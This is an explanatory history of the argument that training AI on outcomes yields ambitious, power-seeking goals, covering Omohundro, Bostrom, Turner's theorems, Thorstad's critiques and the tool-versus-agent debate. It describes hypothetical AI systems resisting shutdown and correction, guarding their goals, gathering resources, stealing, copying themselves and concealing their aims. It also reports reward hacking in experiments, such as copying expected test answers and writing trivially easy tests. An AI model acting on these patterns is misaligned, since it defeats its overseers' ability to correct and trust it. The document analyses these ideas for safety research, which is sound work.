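# How the argument that training AI on outcomes produces ambitious goals developed, 2008–2025

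## What the argument says and the terms it uses

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. One of its central arguments is that if developers train AI to get results on hard real-world tasks, the systems are likely to acquire far-reaching goals of their own and seek power to pursue them. The argument doesn't require developers to intend this or the systems to be malicious. Suppose a company repeatedly rewards an AI system for making businesses succeed. According to the argument, the company will probably end up with a system that plans well, pursues some goal reaching far beyond any one business, and has reason to stop people from switching it off. Writers on AI have put forward versions of this argument since 2008, based on different assumptions.

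### Training by reward

To build a language model, developers first pretrain a neural network by feeding it an enormous amount of text and adjusting its weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) until it predicts that text well. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task. Post-training then prepares the model for use. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries something, the attempt gets a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two common kinds. In RL from human feedback, the reward is based on people's preferences. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program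 can check the answer, and developers use it to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

Reward is a number in the training software that sets the direction in which the algorithm changes the model's weights. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that RL makes high-reward actions more likely but leaves open what objectives, if any, form inside the model. A model that scores well might aim at the reward, at the task, or at something that merely correlated with both during training.

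An episode is one attempt at a training task, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Ordinary RL pushes the model towards behaviour with a high total reward over the episode, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t is the reward at step t and later rewards are often given less weight. An early action therefore gets credit for the later rewards it makes possible, which is how RL can teach a chess program to give up its queen for a checkmate several moves later.

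This pressure often stops at the end of what developers call an episode, but it can extend further. *Scheming AIs* therefore distinguishes the everyday sense of "episode", which is whatever stretch developers choose to call one, from a stricter sense, which is the stretch of time for which training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about consequences beyond it. For example, simple agents were trained in a setting where each day was labelled an episode, and the agent could either keep 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Agents trained with one standard method learned to keep the point. Some trained with another standard method, Q-learning, learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time, so the pressure from training extended past the labelled end of the episode.

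### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

Outcome-based training rewards the result of an attempt, such as a passed test or a right answer, regardless of the steps that led to it. Process-based training rewards each step according to a supervisor's judgment, before the result is known. Researchers developed much of this distinction using school mathematics, in papers such as *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), but it applies to any sequence of actions.

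For example, a model has to write a function that counts the days between two dates. Ten tests check the function, and the model can read them. The model makes three attempts. In each one, it studies the task, picks an approach and writes the code. One scoring scheme gives an attempt 1 if the code passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. In the other, a reviewer marks each step 1 or 0 without running the tests.

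| Attempt | What the model does | Reward for the result | Reviewer's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Studies the task, plans a general calculation, slips on leap years in the code | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| B | Studies the task, plans a general calculation, codes it correctly | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| C | Studies the task, plans to copy the expected answers out of the tests, writes a list of them | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

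Suppose the algorithm strengthens whatever scored above the average of the three attempts and weakens whatever scored below it. The average under the outcome scheme is 2/3, so the algorithm strengthens B and C by 1/3 each and weakens A by 2/3. Copying the answers gains as much as solving the problem. The general plan, which appears in both A and B, is weakened by 1/3 overall. With more attempts, the unlucky leap-year slip would matter less, but copying would keep its advantage because it never fails the tests.

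The reviewer's marks for the second step alone also average 2/3, so the general plan gets +1/3 twice and copying gets −2/3. The model learns to do what the reviewer approves of, so the training is only as good as the reviewer's judgment. A reviewer who missed the slip would strengthen it, and one who failed to understand a brilliant plan would weaken the plan.

Real training produces a milder problem than the cheating in attempt C. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained one model on final answers alone and another to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. The two got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with a right answer, 19.8% of the first model's contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. The annotators disagreed a good deal about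 what counted as a fault, which makes this gap less certain. One solution gave the right number of face masks a man uses every two days, but relied on the false statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

Giving each step its own mark doesn't make training process-based if later rewards still reinforce earlier steps. In an experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote its own tests for a coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. It got one mark for the correctness of the tests and another for the share of them that its code passed. Under ordinary RL, which adds the two marks together, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on proper tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers then kept the same marks but rewarded each step only for its own. Measured reward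 fell and the code improved, because the reward for passing the tests no longer reinforced writing easy ones.

The supervisor also has to judge a step by how good it looks before its results are known. In a second experiment, the model had to summarize loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a decision was then based on the summary. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scored the summary by the resulting decision, the score again depended on results, and the model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone.

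In practice, there is no sharp line between the two kinds of training. *The spectrum* (2022), a post by Ought, a research organisation that favours supervising process, gives the example of an AI business adviser. Developers could train it on the returns its decisions eventually brought, which rewards what looks good in hindsight. They could train it to imitate decisions that a well-equipped human supervisor approves before the results are known. Or they could have it imitate such decisions and use a prediction of long-term returns to choose among those that look about equally good.

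### Planning and ambition

Consequentialist reasoning means choosing actions by their predicted consequences. Here the term describes how a system thinks, not the ethical theory of the same name. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a chess program that searches many moves ahead and plays the move with the best expected result. People do the same across unrelated areas of life. They might win a chess tournament for the prize money, use it to rent a car, and drive to buy milk.

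A system can act as if it forecasts the results of its actions without doing so. A program that has learned the video game Pong, for example, may simply repeat what won before, with no forecast of what happens if the paddle moves left. Arbital calls such systems pseudoconsequentialist. When their surroundings change, their old moves stop working, while a system that forecasts can work out new ones. Training on results can produce both kinds of system.

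A planning system's goal can be small or large. *Scheming AIs* points out that a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might learn the goal "get gold coins in the next ten minutes" or "get gold coins over all time". Both can produce the same behaviour and reward during training. The first goal is limited to the task, whereas an ambitious goal concerns large or lasting effects on the world, beyond the task and the episode at hand. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use the wider term "broadly-scoped goals" for goals that apply to long timeframes, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations.

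A longer-lasting goal isn't always more ambitious. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem might have the goal that somebody solves it, even if that happens after the five minutes are up. That goal outlasts the episode, but it's modest. If an episode lasts for months and the task is to run a company, a goal that stops at the end of the episode can still be very ambitious.

### The five steps

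With these terms the argument divides into five steps.

1. Demand: developers will train AI for ambitious tasks and judge it by results.
2. Planning: such training yields systems that choose actions by predicted consequences.
3. Goals: those systems acquire goals of their own that reach beyond the task.
4. Misfit: the goals differ from the ones the developers intended.
5. Power: such goals give the systems reason to gain power and to resist correction.

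No author stated all five steps in this form. This report uses them to compare versions of the argument, which often merge two steps or assume one without saying so. Holden Karnofsky's *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay for lay readers on his blog Cold Takes, comes about as close to the full set as any single text.

The claim about demand is a forecast of what people will want AI to do. Karnofsky assumes that developers will keep pushing AI to be more autonomous and creative, and imagines rival teams using AI to build ever more successful snack companies. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, pictures one model trained on a wide variety of hard tasks. But tasks judged by results need not be ambitious. RLVR, for example, can train AI on the results of maths problems, which are hardly ambitious. Some ambitious work is also difficult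 to judge by results. Ought notes that for forecasts that run over decades, collecting results to train on is somewhere between expensive and impossible, so anyone who wants AI to do such work may have to judge it some other way. In other jobs, results are easier to judge than the steps that lead to them. Uesato and colleagues mention the layout of computer chips, where power use and area are simple to score but judging each design choice takes an expert.

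The Pong player remains a problem for the planning step because it shows that a system can earn reward for results without forecasting anything. The step therefore needs a reason why hard tasks are different. Ngo and colleagues argue that planning is often an efficient way to use limited data, and that it matters most when actions have long-term effects. If they are right, repeating what worked before is enough to play Pong but not to run a laboratory.

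Even a very good planner may have no goals beyond its task. A chess program plans many moves ahead, but never past the end of the game. So the step about goals has to explain why training would produce anything wider. One reason is that a goal is simpler without a time limit. If training tends to find simple goals, it may find "solve the problem" rather than "solve the problem, and stop caring after five minutes". On the other hand, training doesn't directly push a model to care about what happens after the episode, and it works against a long-term goal whenever that goal reduces reward. *Scheming AIs* describes a model that spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. The model would get no reward, and training would weaken whatever led it to write the letter. The dispute is largely over how often a long-term goal would reduce reward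 in this way.

An ambitious goal might be exactly the one the developers wanted, so misfit needs a separate argument. In the dates example, the developers wanted working software, but the reward fitted "make the tests pass" just as well. Karnofsky adds the case of a human judge who is sometimes mistaken. A model that tells the truth loses reward on every question the judge has wrong, so the unintended rule of saying what the judge will believe can score higher than the intended rule of telling the truth.

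The last step rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Power-seeking here means gaining or keeping resources, influence or freedom from correction because they help with other goals. Ngo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and add that a robot with only that goal needs to survive only until the coffee arrives. A system with a goal about the next fifty years can use survival, money and influence throughout that time. It also has reason to stop people from changing the goal, because a changed system would no longer pursue it. How much power is worth seeking therefore depends on how far the goal extends, and also on what the system can do and what it would risk by trying.

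## Omohundro's "basic AI drives" of 2008 and the later attempts to prove them

The last step of the argument, which concerns power, was developed first. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) tried to show that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. He posted the paper on his website in November 2007, and it appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that an advanced AI will tend to improve itself, protect itself and gather resources whatever its goal is, because these things help it achieve that goal. He called such tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

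### The drives one by one

Omohundro's running example is a robot that plays chess. In a ten-minute talk of March 2008, published the next year as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicted that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being unplugged, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal. It would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He defined an intelligent system as anything that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. This definition covered any goal and any machinery, from neural networks to theorem provers.

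Self-improvement matters more than any single good move because a better search algorithm would help the chess robot in every future game. A robot that can rewrite its own code therefore has a strong reason to do so. It also has a reason for caution, since a change that accidentally altered its goals would last just as long. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. He thought it hopeless to forbid the changes. If designers locked the robot out of its own code, it would treat the lock as an obstacle to better chess and might get round it by building a second program to run the improved calculations.

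A robot that plans to rewrite itself also needs a precise statement of its goals. Its designers may have left a goal implicit in an algorithm, where a later version could lose it. Goals can also conflict, for instance if the robot should play both draughts and chess. Omohundro expected systems to solve both problems with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. The system then picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* if the system does *a*, and U(*o*) is the utility of *o*.

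Omohundro based this expectation on a theorem from economics. Roughly, an agent can end up giving away resources for nothing unless it behaves as if it maximised expected utility. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning petrol without ever ending up better off by her own standards. Competition among firms or animals removes only the inconsistencies that a rival is currently exploiting, but Omohundro thought a self-improving AI would look for all its possible weaknesses and remove every one that didn't take too many resources to fix.

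Omohundro argued that a system with a utility function will try to protect that function from change. He imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. By the agent's current values, that future would be a disaster, so it has reason to prevent the change. He allowed for a few exceptions. For example, an agent might deliberately acquire a desire for revenge and let its enemies see it, to deter them.

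How designers word the goal also matters. Suppose the robot counts its wins in a register, a slot in its memory. If its utility is the number in the register, it can give up chess and just raise the number, which would gain it nothing if its utility were games really won. A trained model that aims at its reward differs in the same way from one that aims at the task.

The case for self-protection is the shortest. A chess-playing robot plays no chess when switched off, so being off scores very badly by the robot's own standard. Omohundro (2016) reduced his case to this point in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew could follow it and explain it to friends, but that members of his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

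Lastly, space, time, matter and energy help with nearly every goal, and a goal about chess doesn't include the interests of whoever has them now. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro's later restatement of the argument, lists ways to get these resources from others, starting with trade and ending with murder.

### Goals that are already there

Omohundro's systems have goals from the start. In his talk, he says they come to resemble rational agents through "learning and self-improvement", but he doesn't discuss rewards, episodes or how a training process might instil a goal. Of the five steps, he argues for power and, in part, for planning, and he assumes goals. Yudkowsky later made the claim that hard tasks themselves produce planners. Omohundro's argument doesn't need misfit either, because the robot has the goal its makers intended and the trouble comes from everything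 they left out of it.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, objects to the chess example on the grounds that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the space of positions it searches. That is true of ordinary chess programs. A program that plans only over legal moves can't plan to stop someone from unplugging it. But Omohundro partly answered this objection in his talk, where he said the system needs some ability to model the future effects of its actions. His argument applies to a robot that plans about the room it stands in, but not to every program that is brilliant at chess. If playing chess brilliantly is enough to count as advanced, his claim to cover advanced systems "of any design" was too strong.

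*AI prediction case study 5*, part of a review of famous predictions about AI, divides Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. The review finds strong evidence for the weak claim in his paper. The strong claim also depends on which AI systems people will build, and an argument that ignores how systems get their goals offers little evidence about that.

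In the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, warned in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* against the temptation to ask what "AIs" will "want". Human minds resemble one another because people share a brain design. AI systems have no such common design, and the range of possible minds is vastly wider than the range of human minds. He argued that people have to pick out one particular system and be able to justify the claim that its effects will be good, rather than look for reasons why AI in general would be friendly or hostile.

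Yudkowsky's chapter also discusses a proposal to train machines to recognize happiness from human facial expressions and then make people happy. He objects that a powerful system trained this way might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. This is an example of misfit, a step Omohundro's argument doesn't need. The two men held similar views on power, since Yudkowsky also expected an AI indifferent to people to treat their atoms as raw material. Their positions are compatible, because one can predict that a system will seek money or time without knowing its final goal.

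### Bostrom's two theses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented the two ideas together in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be, a final goal being one that a system has for its own sake. A superintelligent machine's only final goal might therefore be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

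Bostrom then uses the instrumental convergence thesis to explain what can still be predicted about such a machine. He argues that some things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. Later writers adopted his thesis, including Carlsmith in his 2021 report on power-seeking AI.

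Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, and nobody would call that a drive. He was also more cautious than Omohundro about claiming that agents would seek consistency. An agent with inconsistent probabilities can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but one that never expects to meet a bookmaker, or refuses to bet, has little reason to make them consistent. Survival needs qualifying too, since a program that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy, so long as something with its goals survives.

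Bostrom discusses resources at the greatest length. He argues that a superintelligence without rivals could acquire whole galaxies by building a single self-replicating space probe, so even small benefits would justify doing it. His example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there really are 32, then to check its checks, and so on indefinitely, as long as it had no better use for those resources.

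Even for Russell's coffee robot, then, a modest goal limits how much power is worth seeking only if gaining more power has drawbacks. For any system that people build in the near future, it surely does, because gaining power takes effort and time and risks getting caught. Bostrom accepts that agents may not find it worthwhile to expand at all if they lack technology that makes expansion easy or face competitors of similar strength. The thesis is therefore strongest for a machine that has already overcome its rivals.

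Bostrom's view of where goals come from was still close to Omohundro's. He wrote of goals "set by the programmers" and guessed that a machine that only calculates the digits of pi would be easier to build than one with humane values. The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how likely a training process is to produce each of them.

### Counting reward functions

Bostrom's wording leaves open how wide a "wide range" of goals is, and how to predict behaviour from something's usefulness. Several researchers have tried to make this precise.

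Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made an early attempt at a proof in 2015. The philosopher David Thorstad describes their model in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). It divides the universe into regions, and a superintelligent agent adds up its utility over the regions and moves resources among them. The agent is willing to strip a region it is indifferent to, and wants to if the resources would bring more utility elsewhere. Thorstad objects that this result is about trade-offs and depends little on instrumental convergence. If people live in the stripped region, they suffer because the agent cares so little about what happens there, and the model gives no reason to expect such an agent.

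In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues looked instead for what most goals have in common. They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for RL. The world is a finite set of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action that leads to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function *R* gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the largest possible total reward, where a reward *t* steps away counts for γᵗ of its value. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more patient the agent.

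Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well an optimal agent would do from a given state *s*, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward for being in *s* at the start, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

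For example, suppose a robot has two possible actions. One shuts it down permanently. The other takes it into a corridor with three rooms, and it stays in whichever room it enters. Each state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. After shutdown the robot has only one future, with an average reward of 1/2, so the POWER of being shut down is 1/2. From the corridor it can choose the room with the highest reward. The highest of three such rewards averages 3/4, so the corridor's POWER is 3/4.

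If the robot is extremely patient, its optimal action depends almost entirely on the reward at its final resting place. There are four possible resting places, each equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of them are rooms, so staying on is optimal in three cases out of four.

Turner and colleagues use symmetry to get a more general result, without assuming that rewards are random. They start with any reward function that favours shutdown and swap the rewards of two end states.

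| Rewards | Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Room C | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Shut down |
| Shutdown and A swapped | 5 | 9 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| Shutdown and B swapped | 3 | 5 | 9 | 1 | Stay on |
| Shutdown and C swapped | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 | Stay on |

There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four end states. Six put the 9 on shutdown and 18 put it on a room, which gives 3/4 again. The general theorem applies when the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with some states' labels swapped. Under certain conditions on the environment's layout, every reward function that favours the smaller set of futures can then be paired with one that favours the larger. So among all the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

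Turner and colleagues conclude that sufficiently patient optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown when they can't leave the shutdown state and could end up in other states instead. In their Pac-Man example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning reward to the game's states make it optimal to stay alive, although few of them resemble the real scoring.

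A robot with γ = 0 values only the very next state. It compares shutdown with the corridor, and each is better half the time. So even in this idealised setting, the incentive to stay on depends on how far ahead the agent's rewards reach, which the goals step has to establish.

More POWER doesn't always make an action optimal, either. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one road leads to a junction with access to three destinations, and a shortcut leads directly to two of them. The junction has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but the shortcut is optimal for two out of three reward functions because it reaches their best destination sooner.

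### How much power

An agent that keeps its choice of three rooms would not necessarily try to rule the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it. They write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower anyone else.

Thorstad (2026) examines this gap in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separating three claims that discussions of convergence often run together. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals, the second is that a wide range of agents would actually pursue power, and the third is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. As an example, he says that money would help him with many of his goals and that he hopes for his salary every month, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even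 if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but most of the evidence is for the first.

A defender could answer that an AI may have nothing like those other cares. That may be true, but the argument then depends on what goals AI systems have, which the general usefulness of power can't establish.

Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, tested Bostrom's list in *Instrumental divergence* by asking what rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were drawn at random. He found a bias towards keeping one's desires, towards choices that leave more choices for later, and towards leaving less to chance. His analysis didn't support the rest of the list, including acquiring resources. Thorstad reports that Gallow adds that disempowering humans might even reduce the AI's options, since it would have fewer agents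 to deal with.

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favorable to the thesis. Tarsney concludes that it contains some truth but may not predict much, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. Gold and an army both give an agent power, for example, but which gives more depends on its goal. The ranking is easier when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. This agrees with Bostrom's conditions. Convergence supports firm predictions about a system close to total control, but much weaker ones about a system that shares power with many others.

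### From possible goals to trained ones

The three-in-four figure is a share of possible reward functions. Turning it into a probability for real systems requires some account of how those systems get their goals.

It isn't obvious what *R* corresponds to in a trained system. It could be the reward in the training software, but people choose that reward; they don't pick it at random. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good one, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. If *R* is instead the internal goal that the system ends up with, the theorem needs a premise about what training tends to produce. Thorstad calls the lack of such assumptions "designer neutrality". People want to know what will happen given the choices that developers will make, and a count of all possible reward functions leaves those choices out.

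The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad suggests replacing the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of states in which the system does harmless things like counting sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has nine states, the example has twelve possible end states, so three quarters of reward functions now favour entering Dreamland.

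Thorstad argues that either the prediction is right, and engineers have an easy fix, or a sensible agent would treat nine ways of counting sheep as much the same thing, and the number of states was never a good guide to what agents prefer. The second option is far more plausible, and it seriously weakens the step from the theorem to a forecast. Real goals treat huge numbers of states as equally good or equally worthless, rather than giving each state its own independent reward.

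Follow-up work has tried to bring the theorems closer to trained systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 paper by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, dropped the assumption that agents are optimal, which real ones rarely are. It required only that the decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. When one group of outcomes is sufficiently larger than another, most settings lead to the larger group, even if the agent isn't optimal. Turner and Tadepalli applied the idea to policies learned in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their result deals with the complaint about optimality, but it is still a count of settings, and developers don't choose their settings at random.

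Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár addressed the effect of training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They considered all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and assumed that the agent ends up with one of these at random. The agent then faces a choice about shutdown in a situation it never met in training. Since the training rewards don't constrain how the agent values the new states, goals that value them very differently fit the training equally well. The earlier symmetry argument therefore applies again, and under these assumptions the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

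This is the best link so far between the theorems and real systems, but it depends on the "at random" assumption. Suppose training has taught the robot at the fork that shutdown is worth 0.9, while the three rooms are new to it and their values are each drawn at random between 0 and 1. Shutdown is best if all three rooms fall below 0.9, which has a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%. Training has therefore cut the chance that the robot prefers to stay on from 75% to 27%. With thirty new rooms, however, that chance rises to about 96%, because at least one of them will probably beat 0.9 by luck.

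All of this depends on treating the thirty values as independent, and Thorstad has a good example against doing so. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her. Each extra crime adds to the number of ways to rearrange his values so that some crime ranks highest, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He didn't learn a separate value for each crime, and whatever puts him off robbery also puts him off the others.

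Thorstad thinks AI systems may generalise in the same way. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that it had learned something broader than a list of approved cases. It is weak evidence of how the model would act, since a system can answer an ethical question correctly and still act differently when an action brings reward.

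In the example, a robot that had learned to accept correction would lower the value it gives to all thirty rooms together, because it can reach them only by refusing to shut down. A robot that had learned only that this one shutdown is worth 0.9 would very probably walk into the corridor.

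## Karnofsky's tool AI proposal and Gwern's reply that tools become agents

Holden Karnofsky, whose later essay on Cold Takes comes close to stating all five steps, started out as a critic of the assumption that advanced AI would be an agent, a system that carries out its own plans. In 2012 he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which people kept asking to assess the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he wouldn't recommend it. One of his main objections was that the institute took it for granted that advanced AI would be an agent. People had often referred him to Omohundro's paper for an argument, but Omohundro had assumed the same thing in his definition of AI, which is why his chess robot acts on a goal.

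### Displaying a plan or carrying it out

Karnofsky posted his essay on the forum LessWrong on 11 May 2012, a year after Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had discussed the institute's work by phone. (Jaan Tallinn was one of its supporters.) His main example is Google Maps. It compares possible routes, scores each one by things like distance and traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called this kind of system a tool, and he contrasted its instructions with those of an agent:

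- Tool: (1) work out which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D; (2) show the user A, its likely effects and other actions that score well.
- Agent: (1) work out which action A would maximise P, given D; (2) carry out A.

For Google Maps, A is a route, P might be speed, and D is the map and traffic data. An agent version would drive the car. The tool's second step is not designed to raise P, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the tool to deceive its users. The tool could still misread a question and rank the wrong answer first.

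He thought this should be the default picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. Nearly all the software he knew could run as a tool. IBM's quiz-show program Watson, for example, could list its top answers with their scores. He also guessed that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking any. If so, programmers can keep the scoring and leave out the step that carries out the actions. He wasn't highly confident about this guess, and much of the proposal depends on it.

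Karnofsky answered two objections in advance. The first was that a tool might need more data, and collecting data is an action. He replied that the tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more, and that people could gradually stop reviewing the kinds of request that had proved safe. The second was that teams racing for power would build agents anyway. He didn't deny this, but said it called for security measures against people who launch unsafe agents, and that anyone reckless enough to launch one would be unlikely to use a theory of friendly goals. That is a fair point about the institute's research, but it doesn't defend his view that AI would be built as tools by default, because what people build depends on what they want as well as on what is possible.

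### Early replies

Yudkowsky replied that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. If a strong chess program recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of positions. A useful tool therefore has to select an explanation, and its designers have to decide what makes one explanation better than another. He thought they could get this wrong in the same way that they could get a goal wrong. For example, a tool scored on the accuracy of its predictions could predict to a patient that treatment is hopeless, and the patient might then give up treatment, which would make the prediction accurate.

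He also disputed the claim about ordinary software. Stability control in cars, factory robots and high-frequency trading programs all act without waiting for human approval. Software that shows people things is just easier to notice. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described giving his own programs this kind of autonomy. He would write a program that answered a question, and once it did so reliably, he would let it act with as little human input as possible.

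In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom objected that a tool AI could be dangerous while it is still searching for a solution. In passages that Gwern quotes at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom imagines a programmer who specifies what counts as a solution and leaves the software to find one. A sophisticated search might begin with a plan for the search itself, covering which areas to explore and how to use the available computers. That plan might include getting more computers and removing anyone likely to interrupt. Bostrom concluded that building an agent on purpose could be better, since programmers could then see more easily which criteria determined what it did.

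This shows how consequentialist reasoning could arise inside a system that only answers questions. But Bostrom's catastrophe happens when the software carries out its plan, which requires some route to the outside world. A search confined to its original computers could find the same plan but be unable to carry it out.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's advice could lead to it becoming an agent. He imagines someone asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most capable thing they own. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step needn't be explicit. The plan might be a complicated scheme with that side effect, or it might lead people to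 consult the tool so often that they end up doing whatever it recommends.

A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would stop. The reply was that a tool could suggest a plan and then stop, but the plan could still be to turn it into an agent. This seems right for a planner that searches over every kind of plan and has a model of itself. Google Maps searches only over roads, so it will never recommend being turned into an agent. Armstrong also suggested that the tool might be motivated to hide what it was doing. This assumes the tool has preferences about what happens after it answers, which Karnofsky said a tool would lack.

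### People as the bottleneck

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, gave the fullest reply. He argued that agents would beat tools because they are more valuable to their users and better at learning.

The economic argument is that people want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, preferably without driving. An investor wants money, and even excellent advice about which stock to buy for the next few microseconds is useless if it takes several seconds to read. A tool leaves the last step to a person, and that step takes up a growing share of the total time as AI gets faster.

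Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. If a fraction *p* of a job's time goes on the part that gets faster, and that part becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. When human review takes half the time, *p* is 1/2, and even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the speed. Suppose a job takes an hour of computing and an hour of review:

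| Speed of the AI | Computing time | Review time | Total | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 min | 60 min | 120 min | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 6 min | 60 min | 66 min | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.6 min | 60 min | 60.6 min | 101 times |

When a person has to review the AI's work, a hundredfold improvement in the AI helps hardly more than a tenfold one. The gain from removing the reviewer keeps growing as the AI improves, and at some point a firm may accept a somewhat worse AI to get it.

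The calculation counts delay but leaves out the mistakes that a reviewer catches. Gwern answers that reviewers catch fewer as AI improves. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, people let the programs propose moves and picked among them. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who follow a machine's advice all day also lose the skill they need to question it.

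In chess, though, the goal is fixed and everyone agrees who won. When people disagree about what counts as success, a reviewer supplies a judgment that the program can't get right just by being cleverer. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but he expects the pressure for it to continue.

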